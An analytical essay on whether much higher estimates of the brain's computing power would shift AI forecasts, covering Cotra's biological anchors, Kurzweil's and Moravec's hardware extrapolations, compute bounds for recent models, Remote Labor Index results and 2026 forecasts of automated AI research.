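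Physics limits the extrapolation too. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Robi Rahman finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips has doubled every two years. At that rate, 40 doublings would take 80 years, but ordinary chips can't improve that much. A Rubin chip and its supporting equipment use about 6 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. The minimum energy for a 16-bit FLOP at the Landauer limit is 5 × 10^-20 joules, about 10^7 times lower, which leaves room for 24 doublings. Even at that limit, an ordinary computer performing 10^27 FLOP/s would draw about 50 megawatts.

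### Moravec and Kurzweil

In their early AI forecasts, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each estimated the brain's computing power, then extrapolated the historical price of computing to predict when machines that powerful would be cheap. In 1998, Moravec expected this to happen in the 2020s. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^16 operations per second in the early 2020s, and human-level AI by 2029.

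Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that AI would need software as well as hardware. Moravec argued that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", so software would follow once researchers had fast enough machines. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software.

Kurzweil's forecast of hardware prices was too optimistic. At a Rubin rack's price per FLOP/s, $1,000 buys about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2026, which is eight doublings short of his figure. Yet a computer powerful enough to meet most estimates of the brain's computation already existed in 2020, although nobody had software that would make it perform like a person. Carlsmith notes that this computer, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and cost around $1 billion.

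The date when hardware matches the brain depends on how much somebody will pay for one machine, and AI may arrive on a different date. Hameroff's higher figure delays the hardware match by decades, but it delays AI only if AI requires that much hardware.

### Training costs and Cotra's biological anchors

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, in which a program runs on a huge number of examples and adjusts itself after each batch. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system once. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, trained on about five million games against itself.

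In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that took training into account. She first used brain estimates, including Carlsmith's, to judge how much computation a system capable of transforming the economy would perform each second. She then estimated the total computation needed to train it, using several comparisons with biology that she called anchors. Finally, she projected hardware prices, software efficiency and companies' willingness to spend to estimate when someone could afford the training.

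The smallest anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, this is 10^24 FLOPs, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than children. Other anchors assumed that developers would train a neural network about as large as the brain with something like current methods. The largest was the computation performed over the whole history of animal evolution. Cotra weighted each anchor and combined the results into a probability for each year.

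The effect of a higher brain estimate depends on the anchor. If the brain performs 10^27 FLOP/s, the lifetime anchor rises by the same factor of 10^12, to 10^36 FLOPs. The anchors based on neural networks rise more, because a larger network usually needs more training examples as well as more computation for each. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the network's size, training computation grows with the square of its size. A factor of 10^12 then becomes 10^24, which takes about 80 doublings, or 135 years at the current rate.

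Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) says this no longer seems plausible and puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on hardware prices and on how much companies would spend. Her main mistake, which did not involve neurons, was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. She based this largely on one study of image recognition, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual improvement multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and a 200% annual improvement multiplies it by 243, a 65-fold difference.

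### What single cells would add to the evolution anchor

Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to repeat the search by which natural selection produced the human brain. It counts what nervous systems have computed since the first neurons appeared, almost a billion years ago. Most animals alive at any time are tiny worms, so the average animal needs little computation:

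10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^16 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^41 FLOPs

Her own figure was about 10^41. A bacterium or a paramecium adds nothing to this total, because it has no neurons.

If processing inside single cells counts, the anchor rises enormously, even without microtubules. The Earth has roughly 10^30 bacteria, and a model of *E. coli* searching for food needs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Bacteria have existed for at least three billion years, or 10^17 seconds:

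10^30 bacteria × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^17 seconds = 10^51 FLOPs

This estimate is ten orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure, and would delay the date when a fixed budget could pay for the search by 33 doublings, or 56 years. It also falls within the range of 10^50 to 10^52 operations that Lloyd and Reilly estimated for all life by a different method.

Cells with a nucleus add less to the total than bacteria do, unless their microtubules compute. Kurian's figures imply about 10^26 such cells. If each ran at the 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s of the model paramecium for 5 × 10^16 seconds, together they would contribute about 10^49 FLOPs, or 1% of the bacterial total. At Hameroff's 10^16 operations per second per cell, they would contribute 5 × 10^58 operations.

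Neurons inherited much of their machinery from single cells, which is a reason to include at least some of this computation. But an AI developer doesn't have to rediscover that machinery. Artificial networks already have units that combine signals and connections that change with experience, and they run on chips that need no metabolism. Most bacteria were also not part of any search for intelligence. The anchor is better understood as a generous upper limit on the computation that search would need, and extending it to every cell raises the limit without making AI harder to build.

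Similar objections apply to some of the organisms Cotra did count, such as worms, most of which contributed as little to human intelligence as most bacteria did. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of criticisms, offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics. An energy-based method could avoid modeling each nervous system, but it would still require deciding which organisms' energy use to count.

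### What AI systems do on known hardware

The largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates as of mid-2026 was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. That is 500 times the lifetime anchor at 10^15 FLOP/s, but Cotra's evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger than the Grok 4 run. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOPs and labels that estimate speculative. Newer models have probably used more. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOPs by November 2026.

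That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its prices and test results but not its computing requirements. Its price allows a rough upper limit on the computing power one running copy uses. Customers pay $40 per million output tokens, the word fragments a model produces, or $0.00004 per token. If the price covers the cost of the chips, and a GB300 costs its owner $2.31 an hour, then each token can use at most

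0.00004 × (2.5 × 10^15 × 3,600 / 2.31) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 FLOPs

At an assumed 100 tokens per second, one copy of Fable 5.2 would use no more than 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Cheaper chips or lower-precision arithmetic could make this limit a few times higher. Actual use is probably far lower, since a language model needs about two FLOPs per token for each parameter it uses. A model with a trillion parameters active for every token would need only about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s at that speed. A copy of Fable 5.2 therefore probably uses computing power within Carlsmith's range for the brain.

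One of the most relevant tests of such a system is the Remote Labor Index. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that people had been paid for, and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports these scores for more recent models:

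| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Fable 5.2 can also divide work among many copies of itself. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a team of more than 1,000 copies that built a prototype operating system in eight days, starting from an empty folder. The system runs on a laptop and has a windowed interface and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. A similar team took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check line by line.

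If each copy ran at its upper limit, 1,000 copies would perform about 10^25 FLOPs in eight days. A brain running at Hameroff's figure of 10^27 operations per second would perform that many operations in a hundredth of a second. If professional work required anything close to that rate, these systems should not be able to do it.

The remaining 59% of freelance projects probably don't need the extra computation, though Hameroff could argue that they do. Fable 5.2 recently more than doubled Fable 5.1's score, while Anthropic cut the price of output tokens from $50 to $40 per million. Price isn't a direct measure of computation, and the newer model may use more tokens per project, but even a tenfold increase in computation would be tiny compared with a factor of 10^11. Better training is a more likely explanation for the improvement.

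People still learn from much less text than language models do. Processing inside neurons might explain part of this advantage, but so might the brain's evolved starting structure. A brain would have to perform 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 30 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. So even if a person's learning took as much computation as a large training run, the estimate for the brain would rise only a little above Carlsmith's range.

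An AI system that completes a project with 10^15 FLOP/s shows that this much computation is enough for that project, but a brain may use a different amount. The index also covers only work that freelancers can do remotely, so it provides little evidence about tasks such as running across rough ground or bringing up a child.

The results have even less bearing on emulation or consciousness. An emulation that included electrical activity within neurons would need 2.5 million Rubin chips at Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^22 FLOP/s, regardless of how well AI systems perform at work. If Orch OR is right, an ordinary computer could complete every project in the index without being conscious.

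### What forecasters use instead of the brain

Forecasters now have AI systems to measure, so they need a biological comparison less. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, began with time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers.

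Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and that researchers disagree about whether the time-horizon trend will accelerate. They therefore began to use "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, then extrapolate to the level expected of an automated coder. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after two.

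The group's model still includes computing power. It calculates how much "effective compute", meaning hardware multiplied by software efficiency, an automated coder will need. The group bases that requirement on the performance of existing AI systems, whereas Cotra based hers on the brain.

The most recent forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relies heavily on a METR report about Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They then use several methods to predict when a company would prefer a fully automated research staff to the best human researchers working without AI:

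| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI systems' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

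All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost all tasks before 2028.

The methods agree partly because they draw on overlapping evidence. Staff may overstate how much AI helps them, and METR's range is wide. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. The evidence changed quickly, but the model was also badly wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

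Discovering that neurons perform 10^27 operations per second would not change any of the measurements behind these forecasts. It would change the forecast dates only if it gave forecasters a reason to expect progress to stall, for instance because some human abilities depended on computation that no affordable machine could supply. Such a limit would show up as a group of tasks on which AI systems stopped improving despite better training and more hardware.
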